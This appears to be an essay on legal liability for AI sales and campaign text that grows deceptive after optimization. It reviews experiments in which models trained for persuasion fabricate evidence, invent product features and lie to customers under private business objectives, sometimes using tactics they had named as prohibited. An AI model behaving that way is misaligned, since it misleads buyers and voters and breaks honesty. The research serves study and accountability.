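# Who is liable when a language model becomes deceptive after being optimized for sales or votes

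## The parties, the harms and the law that applies

Large language models generate text based on patterns in their training data. Shops use them to write product descriptions, and political campaigns use them to draft speeches and messages. Most of these users start from a general-purpose model that another company released, and some train it further, or hire a firm to do so, to sell more goods or win more votes. This extra training can make false statements more common. Optimization-induced deception means false or misleading statements that become more frequent because someone trained or instructed a model to win sales, votes or attention, whether or not anyone intended them.

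Several companies may have contributed to a model's deceptive statement that a customer or voter believes, and neither American nor European Union law has a single rule for deciding which of them is liable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tort law (the law of civil wrongs), contract law and criminal law already apply to AI companies, but leaves open whether they suit harms that involve several companies and are hard to trace to a design choice.

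### Base models, fine-tuning and the three roles

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. They chose "foundation" to convey that such a model is important but unfinished. They warned that every adapted model inherits the foundation's flaws, so the origin of a false statement matters a great deal to liability. Below, "base model" means the general-purpose model as its developer released it.

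Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what text comes out. It takes little computing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to compete for customers, voters and social-media users, and each run took about one to two hours on a single graphics chip. Writing a prompt steers the model for one task without changing its weights.

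A firm can fine-tune an open-weight model itself or use a developer's hosted service, and the choice affects what the developer can know. Anyone can download open weights and train them without the developer's involvement. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends its data to the developer's servers for training, so the developer can inspect the job or refuse it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the hosted arrangement as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and the computing power and earns money from both, while the customer supplies data and expertise. OpenAI's hosted service rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune a model on election material but accepted their sales job. No one could block their training of the open-weight models Qwen and Llama.

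The developer trains and releases the base model, the fine-tuner trains it further, and the deployer uses it with customers or voters. One firm can hold more than one of these roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats adapting the model as part of the deployer's job, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* gives the example of two companies that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data and then market the results. Each of those companies is both fine-tuner and deployer, so it is responsible for the training as well as the text its customers read. A developer that fine-tunes its own model for a client also holds two roles, and one that builds and runs everything in-house holds all three.

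*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that when the roles are split, no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, adds that the firm facing the customer, often a small one, may lack the power or access to fix a problem that began earlier in the supply chain. This is a fair point about a model's weights but a weaker one about a product pitch, which a retailer can compare with the product before publishing it.

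### One model, three harms

One hypothetical case is enough to illustrate the legal questions. A developer releases an open-weight model, and a marketing firm downloads it and fine-tunes it on records of which sales pitches shoppers chose. A retailer then uses the fine-tuned model to write pitches for its online shop, instructing the model to stay true to each product's description.

In the phone-case version, the pitch describes a $20 hard plastic case as soft silicone. The product description doesn't mention the material. 100,000 people buy the case, spending $2 million in total. The case works, so their true loss is probably smaller, perhaps the difference in value between a silicone case and a plastic one. It wouldn't make sense for any one buyer to hire a lawyer over $20.

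In the injury version, the product is a phone case with a built-in battery, and the pitch includes a promise that an automatic cut-off stops the battery from overheating. The case has no such feature, and its manufacturer never said it had. A buyer who relies on the promise leaves the case charging overnight, and the resulting fire causes an injury with damages of $1 million.

In the campaign version, a political campaign replaces the retailer, and the marketing firm trains the model on voters' reactions. The model writes a message with an invented statistic about the opposing candidate. Some voters believe it, but they have paid nothing and suffered no injury.

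The silicone example comes from an experiment by El and Zou. They prompted the model to stay true to the product description. But after training on the choices of simulated shoppers, a model described a watch case as soft and flexible silicone, a material the description did not mention. Before training, the model's pitch had made no claim about material.

### Deception without intent

In ordinary speech, someone who deceives knows the truth and hides it. American fraud law uses roughly the same meaning, generally requiring the victim to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. None of the companies in the phone-case version had either state of mind.

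Consumer-protection law asks for much less. The leading American test comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) defined deception by three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. The agency judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
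3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product or service.

Nothing in the list concerns the seller's state of mind, and the agency need not show that any particular buyer was fooled. The silicone claim meets the test fairly easily because it is an express statement, reasonable shoppers would take it at face value, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The agency also treats safety claims as material, which covers the invented cut-off. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) calls it well settled that motive is irrelevant to deception, citing a 2005 federal appeals court decision and the FTC's own 1991 ruling against the food company Kraft.

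So the retailer can still be liable even though it instructed the model to be truthful. The instruction may help to show that the retailer took some care, which matters in negligence, but shoppers never saw it. They saw the word "silicone", which is a claim that can be checked. The retailer would have a better argument if the pitch had promised only "high-quality materials", as another of El and Zou's trained models did, because the FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

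The test is harder to apply to the two companies that never addressed the shoppers. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. According to Sayyed, a footnote in the proposal separates deliberate steering from hallucinations, which are false outputs that result from the technology's limits. A model trained to sell fits neither category well, because someone chose sales as the goal but nobody chose the claim about silicone. Sayyed wants the agency to apply its principle to every undisclosed objective, provided there is evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered. Even then, the proposal would do little against the marketing firm, because its customer is the retailer, which knows what the training was for.

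Intent still matters under other statutes. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports law professor Paul Ohm's testimony that American hacking law fits autonomous software badly, partly because it requires a person to gain access intentionally.

### The bodies of law

**Negligence** means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. A claim against the marketing firm would depend on whether it checked if training on sales had made the model less accurate, and whether a reasonable firm would have checked.

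Under **product liability** law, American courts came to hold manufacturers liable for flawed individual items, such as a bottle that explodes, even when the manufacturer had taken all reasonable care (Sharkey 2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). For designs and warnings, most courts moved to tests closer to negligence, weighing a design's benefits against its risks or judging whether a warning was reasonable. The maker of a component that someone else builds into a finished product can also be liable, and a base model might be such a component. Whether software counts as a product is still disputed. Sharkey suggests that a mass-market model looks like a product, while one fine-tuned for a single client may look more like a service. In the injury version, the battery case is plainly a product, so the dispute is over whether the model that described it is one too.

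The **economic-loss rule** limits both of these routes. Under this rule, tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss from a defective product. The US Supreme Court adopted a version of it for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). The rationale is that a buyer whose product is only worth less than promised has lost the benefit of a bargain, which contract law exists to protect. The rule blocks most negligence and product-liability claims over the silicone, even if the falsehood is clear and the total loss is large. It does not block the $1 million claim, because that buyer suffered a bodily injury. States differ on the exceptions, especially for fraud and careless misstatements.

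**Contract law** therefore matters to the phone-case buyers. Under the American law of sales, a seller's description of goods can become an express warranty, a binding promise, even if the seller didn't intend to give one. But the buyers' contract is with the retailer, not with the marketing firm or the developer. Those companies may have agreed among themselves who bears a loss, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such agreements divide the loss between provider and deployer and do nothing for the person harmed.

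**Agency law** makes one party, the principal, responsible for what another does on its behalf, as an employer is for an employee. The software industry also uses "agent" for programs that act on their own, which causes confusion because an agent in the traditional legal sense is a person or an organisation. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, would avoid the problem by treating these programs as tools. Zweifel-Keegan reports his argument that describing AI agents in human terms can shield companies from responsibility for results they caused. Whether the program is treated as an agent or a tool, the retailer is responsible for the program's sales pitches. The toolmaker faces less risk of liability. Under Ferguson, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson had objected to penalising the developer of a multipurpose tool on the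 grounds that third parties could use it to deceive.

**Consumer-protection law** includes the federal ban on deceptive practices, similar state statutes, and EU rules on unfair commercial practices. It fits the phone-case version best, though the FTC has little record of using it this way. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counted at least 13 AI enforcement actions between September 2024 and August 2026, all concerning companies' claims about their AI tools.

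**AI-specific statutes** divide responsibility more deliberately, but within narrow limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the obligations of its provider, though each law has its own test for what counts as substantial. Colorado's 2026 statute divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), it does so only for discrimination arising from consequential decisions, which excludes phone cases, battery fires and campaign messages.

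### Regulators and private claims

A company can break the law without owing its victims compensation. Many statutes create duties that only a public authority can enforce, through orders and fines. The FTC Act is one of them, so a shopper cannot sue under it. An injured person who brings a private claim must prove the loss and can recover damages for it. Many state consumer statutes allow both public enforcement and private claims.

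The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is an example of public enforcement. The state is suing OpenAI under California's unfair-competition law, among others, for court orders and penalties. A company or person seeking damages for its own losses would need a separate claim. The injured buyer has good reason to sue alone, but in the phone case public enforcement may be the only practical remedy unless the buyers can combine their $20 claims in a class action.

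| Body of law | Financial loss (silicone claim) | Bodily injury (invented cut-off) | Misled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and warranty | Yes, mainly against the retailer | Often, against the seller | No; voters bought nothing |
| Negligence | Usually no, under the economic-loss rule | Yes, with proof of carelessness | No general claim for a misled voter |
| Product liability | Usually no, for the same reason | Yes for the battery case; disputed for the model | No |
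| Agency | Passes on liability for another's wrong | Passes on liability for another's wrong | Only if some other law makes the statement unlawful |
| Consumer protection | Yes; the best fit | Yes for the false claim; injury damages vary by state | Generally no |
| AI-specific statutes | Rarely | Mostly duties that regulators enforce | Patchy, mostly rules on disclosure and labelling |

The last column is nearly empty because most of this law protects people as consumers or from physical injury. The FTC's materiality test concerns decisions about a product or service, so it doesn't cover decisions about how to vote. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* likewise applies only to commercial speech that the agency has authority to regulate. US constitutional protection for political speech narrows the options further.

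A "yes" in the table means only that a claim of that type exists. The claimant still has to connect the loss to a particular company. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a nearly identical chain, in which one company trains the base model, another fine-tunes it and a third deploys it, and finds that each company's share of the causation is difficult to prove under existing doctrine. The retailer's link to the loss is direct because it published the pitch. A case against the marketing firm needs evidence that its fine-tuning made false claims more likely, and a case against the developer needs evidence that the fault was already in the base model.

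## What experiments show about training models to win sales and votes

Several research groups have counted false claims before and after optimizing a model to sell or persuade, to see whether they become more common. El and Zou's experiment most closely resembles the marketing firm's situation, but the effect it found on sales pitches is small and uncertain. A 2026 experiment that trained models on persuasion alone found a much larger effect, and a study with real people had mixed results.

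### How El and Zou trained the models

El and Zou fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which each have about eight billion weights. For the sales task, they gave the models a description of an electronics product from Amazon and asked for a one-paragraph pitch. For the election task, they provided a congressional candidate's biography and asked for a short campaign speech. For the social-media task, they provided a news article and asked for a post that would attract likes. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing, and in all three prompts they told the models to stay faithful to the source.

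GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each of whom read two competing texts and picked one. The two characters given as examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so their preferences about products such as smartwatches may not match the public's.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most characters preferred, throws away the other, and trains the model to produce more pitches like the winner. It minimises this quantity:

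L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

Here θ is the model's weights, a is the product description, and m_y is the winning pitch together with the reasoning the model wrote before it. π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that the model produces that output from that description, and E is the average over the training examples. Minimising the quantity makes winning pitches more probable.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two pitches:

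L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[Σ log π_θ(t_i | a, m_1, m_2)]

Here t_i is the comment from character i, the sum runs over all 20 characters, and λ is the weight given to the comments, which El and Zou set to 1. Unlike a bare choice, a comment can show which part of a pitch was convincing.

Neither formula has a term for accuracy. If a pitch wins because it mentions an invented silicone cover, training reinforces it just as strongly as an accurate pitch that wins. The prompt still includes the instruction to stay truthful, but training moves the weights towards whatever the audience liked. A marketing firm that trains on records of shoppers' choices would use much the same objective.

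### What happened to the rate of false claims

A second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each output had a particular kind of problem. The table shows the share of outputs it flagged, averaged over three judging runs.

| Test | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
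| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

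The rates rose in nine of the ten rows, whichever training method El and Zou used, and that consistency is the best evidence in the table. In the remaining row, the rate of disinformation in Llama's social-media posts fell by more than a quarter under text feedback.

The sales increases are tiny in absolute terms. Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024, and Qwen's rise from 0.91% to 1.43% is about five more. Only one of the judge's three runs showed an increase for Llama, from 1.76% to 2.73%, while the other two gave 2.54% both before and after training. Chance could easily produce either model's increase in samples of this size, but it could not plausibly explain the near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts.

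The abstract gives a stronger impression. In it, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and the version listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps these original figures. The experiment involved no actual sales. The 6.3% means that the trained Llama model's pitches won about 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's, when an even split would be 50%.

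The two sales figures also come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point advantage but increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% increase came from text feedback. The abstract's election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social-media figures describe a single model trained with a single method. A lawyer could use these mismatches to challenge an expert witness who relied on the abstract.

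After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won against the untrained model's at a rate only 0.08 points above an even split, while flagged misrepresentation rose by more than half. Taken at face value, these results mean the fine-tuner accepted more legal risk for almost no benefit.

### What the judge counted as deception

The disinformation test checks whether the text contains a number or statistic that is missing from the source. It would catch the invented statistic in the campaign example, but it would also flag a true figure the model learned in its original training and miss a false accusation without a number. Populist language, the most common problem in the table, is not necessarily false.

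The sales test checks whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct. A pitch can describe a plastic case as silicone without recommending deception, so the test could miss plain factual errors. A court would want a simpler comparison between each claim and the product description.

El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on 100 examples, 20 for each of the five tests. On sales misrepresentation, the judge matched the human label in 18 of 20 cases, which is some reassurance that it can recognise clear cases. But only ten of those examples were negative, and judging all ten correctly can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%, which would be as large as the sales rates in the table.

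In one of two checks added in a revised version of the paper, 38 people chose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after text-feedback training. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated shoppers. This partly addresses the worry about Dorothy, since the trained pitches do appeal to real people, but the check did not test whether those pitches were true.

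In the other check, El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Sales misrepresentation rose for both models under both methods, by 18.0% on average. Llama trained with text feedback had the largest increase, from 2.44% to 3.58%, and its rate was higher in every run after training than in any run before. Election disinformation did not change on average. The revision therefore strengthens the sales finding slightly and weakens the election finding.

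### A larger effect from training on persuasion alone

A better test needs a reliable way to tell when the model has made something up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides one using records from 1674 to 1913 of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model plays the prosecutor, receives a fixed list of evidence, and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. Any evidence it cites that has no basis in the list is a fabrication.

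They trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. The score was:

r = μ_3 − μ_0 + 0.1 r_f

The juror's belief in conviction is μ_0 at the start and μ_3 after the third turn, and r_f is a small bonus for using the right format. As in El and Zou's formulas, the score does not depend on the truth.

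When a juror began with a 10% belief in conviction, the smaller model initially raised that belief by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised it by 86 points, and fabricated claims had increased from about one per trial to more than six.

The behavior also appeared in tasks outside the training. In a sales task where the model tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, both models made substantially more fabricated claims after the courtroom training. So a firm that trains a model on one product line can't assume that any new problem will be limited to that line.

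This is much stronger evidence than the three extra pitches from Llama, but it also has weaknesses. The models were small, and the juror was simulated. A single model served as both the juror and the judge of fabrications, so its quirks could affect both the reward and the number of fabrications counted.

Wei and colleagues then looked at why fabrication increased. In 8,800 test conversations, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most closely associated with a change in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with a change, but the score did not favor honest tactics over dishonest ones.

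The researchers also asked the models whether specific fabricated claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising fabrications, and they did worse still when asked while playing the prosecutor. Some of the false claims therefore look more like errors than concealment. The difference hardly matters to the buyer, but it makes the model's output harder to call a lie in the ordinary sense.

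The comparison of remedies is the most useful part for a negligence case. Wei and colleagues gave the models a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. Before reinforcement learning began, this reduced unacceptable tactics per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one, but the benefit faded as training continued. In some cases, a model correctly identified a tactic as prohibited in its written reasoning but still used it in its message to the juror. Training the models to spot fabrications made them nearly perfect at detection but barely improved their conduct.

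Changing the score worked better. When Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 points for each unacceptable tactic, the number of such tactics fell by more than half in both models. However, persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. Distortions of fact were harder to remove than coercive language.

A marketing firm could copy this approach fairly easily by using the product description as its list of evidence, though its model would be less persuasive. A firm that trained only on sales and relied on an instruction to be truthful chose the cheaper option, which had a known weakness.

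### Results with real people

In the largest test on humans, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after the conversation. The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and checked a subset of these ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The figures here come from the July 2025 preprint; *Science* published the study later that year.

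Two of their methods resemble what a campaign consultant might do. In one, they trained a separate model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For the open-weight Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. This method did not change the weights of the model that wrote the replies, so a legal rule limited to fine-tuning would not cover it.

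Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama models in the usual sense, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This made no significant difference to persuasion, and accuracy rose by 4.89 points. A defendant will want to cite this result, because the method is very close to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning but had the opposite effect on accuracy. One possible explanation is that the Llama models were copying a more accurate speaker, since the earlier round included conversations with GPT-4o, a more capable model. A marketing firm that trains a model on the pitches of its best human salespeople could see accuracy rise or fall, depending on how honest those salespeople were.

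Accuracy fell much more between two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 release was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the later stages of training between the two, but the details are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether persuasion had anything to do with the drop. A model used by a retailer can therefore become less accurate because the developer updated it, even if nobody else fine-tuned it.

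Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely mechanism. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation, but the models and prompts that produced the most claims also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was prompted to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points but its persuasiveness did not significantly change. If falsehoods are a by-product of making many claims, a defendant can argue against damages that many buyers would have bought the phone case anyway. That argument is weaker against the buyer in the injury example, who left the battery case charging because of one specific false promise.

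Shopping experiments show that persuasive models can also change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a book from a real catalogue in which one in five books was secretly sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them.

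Few participants noticed which books the chatbot had promoted. Salvi and colleagues gave them an average score of 17.9% for identifying them. A "Sponsored" label combined with an advance warning did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. These results concern steering rather than false claims, but they undercut the idea that scepticism of a sales bot will protect shoppers.

### Deception without any fine-tuning

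The chatbots in the book experiment were ordinary models following a prompt. If a prompt alone can also produce false claims, a plaintiff can't blame fine-tuning just because a fine-tuned model said something untrue.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models in customer-service roles. Before each conversation, the model had to show that it knew what the customer was owed, such as a refund to the original payment card. It then received a private business objective that favoured refusing the customer's request, but no instruction to lie. The researchers counted a false claim only if the model had passed the knowledge check, which rules out ignorance of what the customer was owed.

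The models differed widely in how often they made false claims. GPT-5.5 made none in the scored conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 made them in less than 2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in 52% to 54%, depending on how trusting the simulated customer was at the start. Llama-3.1-8B, which El and Zou also used, made them in about half.

The researchers also fine-tuned a few open-weight models to favour the company. This did not significantly increase the rate of false claims, whereas training for honesty significantly reduced it. The experiments were small, so the null result is weak evidence that training a model to favour the company is safe. Still, they tested such training directly, and it did not produce the effect that a plaintiff would need to prove.

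Competition between sellers can have a similar effect to a business objective. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran real data-collection tools for Amazon and Instagram to establish what each one could do. They then gave every tool an AI sales agent that could rewrite the tool's description. The agents' only objective was to get their tool selected more often, and the researchers neither encouraged exaggeration nor asked for honesty in the prompt.

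Tang and colleagues tested five commercial models, and all five began to claim features that the tools did not reliably provide. Descriptions from four of the models ended up with at most 0.8 claims that contradicted the evidence the agent had seen, while those from Gemini 3.8 Flash had 4.7 for the Amazon tools. The AI agents doing the buying could no longer tell good tools from bad ones, and the share of their questions that the chosen tool could answer fell from 89% to about 30%. Tang and colleagues conclude that companies should test how models behave as sellers before using them in that role.

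Instructing a model to be honest may not prevent deception. In the simulated markets of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models with a fixed honesty instruction still invented product attributes in 63% to 80% of listings once the prompt added pressure to win sales. Those rates are far higher than El and Zou's, probably in part because the prompts pushed the models to compete. The models invented much less when they lost reputation and sales for false claims and a prompt reminded them to reconsider after each loss.

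Some of the evidence is less relevant to consumer law than it first appears. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports deceptive behaviour in 44% of competitive interactions in simulated art auctions, again without an instruction to deceive. But one of the tactics was feigning a lack of interest, which human bidders do routinely and which is very different from falsely claiming that a product has a safety feature.

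The retailer's sales prompt could therefore produce false claims before the marketing firm trained the model. Any estimate of the fraction of false claims attributable to that training has to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model under the same prompt.

### What companies could have known

In a negligence case, what a company should have anticipated depends largely on what was public when it acted. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. In 2024 Williams and colleagues found that optimizing models for user feedback could lead them to manipulate vulnerable users. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described what they called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples led to harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. That finding applies less directly to the marketing firm,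 because records of shoppers' choices are not unsafe in the same sense.

None of this earlier work dealt with writing sales pitches. A marketing firm that fine-tuned its model in early 2024 could reasonably say that the specific danger was not yet well documented. That argument became much harder to make after October 2025, when El and Zou published an experiment on almost exactly this use. By October 2026, Wei and colleagues had shown a large increase in fabrication and a way to reduce it.

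The marketing firm could foresee a serious possibility that its model would become less accurate, but even now it could not be sure of this or predict the size of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues saw accuracy improve after one kind of fine-tuning, and El and Zou saw disinformation fall in Llama's social-media posts. The sensible response is to measure the effect by running the model on the same products before and after training and checking its claims against the product descriptions.

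The test is too inexpensive for a firm to justify skipping it on cost. El and Zou needed about 75 hours on one graphics chip for all their reported experiments, including training, generating the texts and testing. A firm with one model and one client would need a fraction of that time, plus some staff time to read the flagged pitches.

The developer is further from the phone case but may know more about its model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found differences between models, which suggests that a developer can find out before release whether its model tends to make false claims under commercial pressure. OpenAI refused El and Zou's election training job, which suggests that at least one developer already treats some of this training as risky.

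A small online shop is unlikely to follow machine-learning research, and a court might not expect it to. Its marketing firm presents itself as a specialist, so it has less excuse for not knowing the research.

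## Tracing a false statement to the base model or to the fine-tuning

The retailer published the silicone claim, so it gains little with shoppers or regulators by blaming the software. The harder dispute is between the marketing firm that fine-tuned the model and the developer that released it, since each can blame the other's work for the falsehood. The best way to trace the source is to run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same products and count the false claims from each. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) argues that liability should depend on the result.

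### Keeping the evidence

The comparison needs both models and a record of how the retailer used them, and no single company holds all of it.

The marketing firm has the fine-tuned weights, the training data, the settings and the reward, which is the score that training raised. It should also keep copies of the model saved during training. Wei and colleagues found that fabrication increased as training went on, and a similar increase across the firm's saved copies would point strongly to the training. Epidemiologists call this pattern a dose–response relationship. The *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the US courts' manual on scientific evidence, treats it as strong but not essential evidence of a cause.

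Storage needs don't excuse a firm for failing to keep its fine-tuned model. El and Zou used a common technique called LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small add-on. Removing the add-on gives back the base model, so a firm that trains this way can save its fine-tuning as one small file and later compare the model with and without it.

The retailer has the prompt, the product description as it stood that day, the log of drafts and the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. Exact wording matters. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which just adding redundant words to a prompt made the output significantly worse.

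Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight base model, provided they note which release they downloaded. A hosted base model stays with its developer, who may update or retire it. The two GPT-4o releases that Hackenburg and colleagues tested differed widely in accuracy, so an expert who tests the wrong release could easily blame the wrong company.

US federal courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order remedies when electronic records are lost. But a shopper may not discover for months that the case is plastic, and routine deletion may have cleared the logs by then. American claimants can demand only documents that still exist. The EU's new product-liability rules add disclosure duties and presumptions. A retailer that may later want to blame its supplier should write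 record-keeping into the contract.

Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit an unmodified reference copy of each general-purpose model. They think this is technically feasible, since model files run from gigabytes to terabytes. The repository would exclude training data, which is too large and sensitive to upload. To encourage developers to take part, they suggest letting courts presume that the base model was at fault if its developer registered no reference copy. The developer could rebut this presumption with documentation, or by letting a neutral third party examine the evidence under a confidentiality agreement. Hacker and Holweg accept that the presumption would need new legislation.

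Without the presumption, the repository would probably contain mostly open-weight models, which outsiders can already copy, and few hosted models, which outsiders can't preserve on their own.

### Running both models

A fair comparison has four steps:

1. Before generating anything, the expert decides how many pitches to produce and what counts as a false claim. For the retailer, that would be any claim that contradicts the product description or has no basis in it.
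2. The expert runs both models on the same products, with the retailer's actual prompt and temperature. If the retailer's system wrote several drafts and picked one, the test has to do the same.
3. Someone shuffles the outputs and removes the labels. Reviewers then check each claim without knowing which model wrote it.
4. The expert compares the two rates and reports the margin of error.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Hacker and Holweg want the developer to test the base model in a generic environment and the fine-tuner to test the adapted model in its intended setting. This is a sensible way to divide safety testing, but comparing those two sets of results can't establish whether fine-tuning caused a false statement. A sales prompt can produce false claims without any fine-tuning, so a base model that did well on generic tests might still have made up the silicone claim. Hacker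 and Holweg's more detailed advice avoids this problem by having companies repeat the same tests on both models.

Running the base model with a neutral prompt that asks only for a description is also useful, because comparing that output with the base model's output under the retailer's prompt shows what the retailer contributed. To isolate the marketing firm's contribution, an investigator can compare the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models under the retailer's prompt.

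### From the comparison to liability

Under Hacker and Holweg's rule, the fine-tuner alone is liable if the base model doesn't produce the harmful output "with statistical significance". If it does, the base model's developer is liable. If both contributed, both may be jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can collect the whole sum from either. In their example, a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance discriminates. The developer is responsible if the base model already discriminated, and the fine-tuner is responsible if the discrimination appeared only after fine-tuning. They make exceptions for a developer that gave inadequate warnings or failed to guard against foreseeable misuse. The rule is a scholarly argument about EU law rather than settled doctrine.

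The rule works well for a fault that is either present or absent. But both of El and Zou's base models made some false sales claims before fine-tuning, so applying the rule literally could make the developer at least partly liable in nearly every case.

Statistical significance is also a poor dividing line because it depends on how many pitches the expert generates. Llama's small increase in flagged sales pitches is far from significant in El and Zou's sample, but the same increase in a sample of a million would be highly significant. Who pays shouldn't depend on the expert's computing budget, so the size of the difference is a better guide.

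### How much of the falsehood comes from the training

The attributable fraction is the share of the fine-tuned model's false statements that exceeds what the base model would have produced:

AF = (p_f − p_b) / p_f

Here p_f is the fine-tuned model's rate of false statements and p_b is the base model's rate. The table applies the formula to three of El and Zou's results. The last column gives the number of outputs an expert would need from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

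| Test | Base rate | Fine-tuned rate | Ratio | Attributable fraction | Extra per million outputs | Outputs needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 1.14 | 12% | 3,200 | 36,000 |
| Qwen, sales, rejection fine-tuning | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.57 | 36% | 5,200 | 6,700 |
| Qwen, social-media disinformation, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 2.89 | 65% | 31,300 | 500 |

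The sample sizes come from a standard formula for comparing two rates:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_f(1 − p_f)] / (p_f − p_b)²

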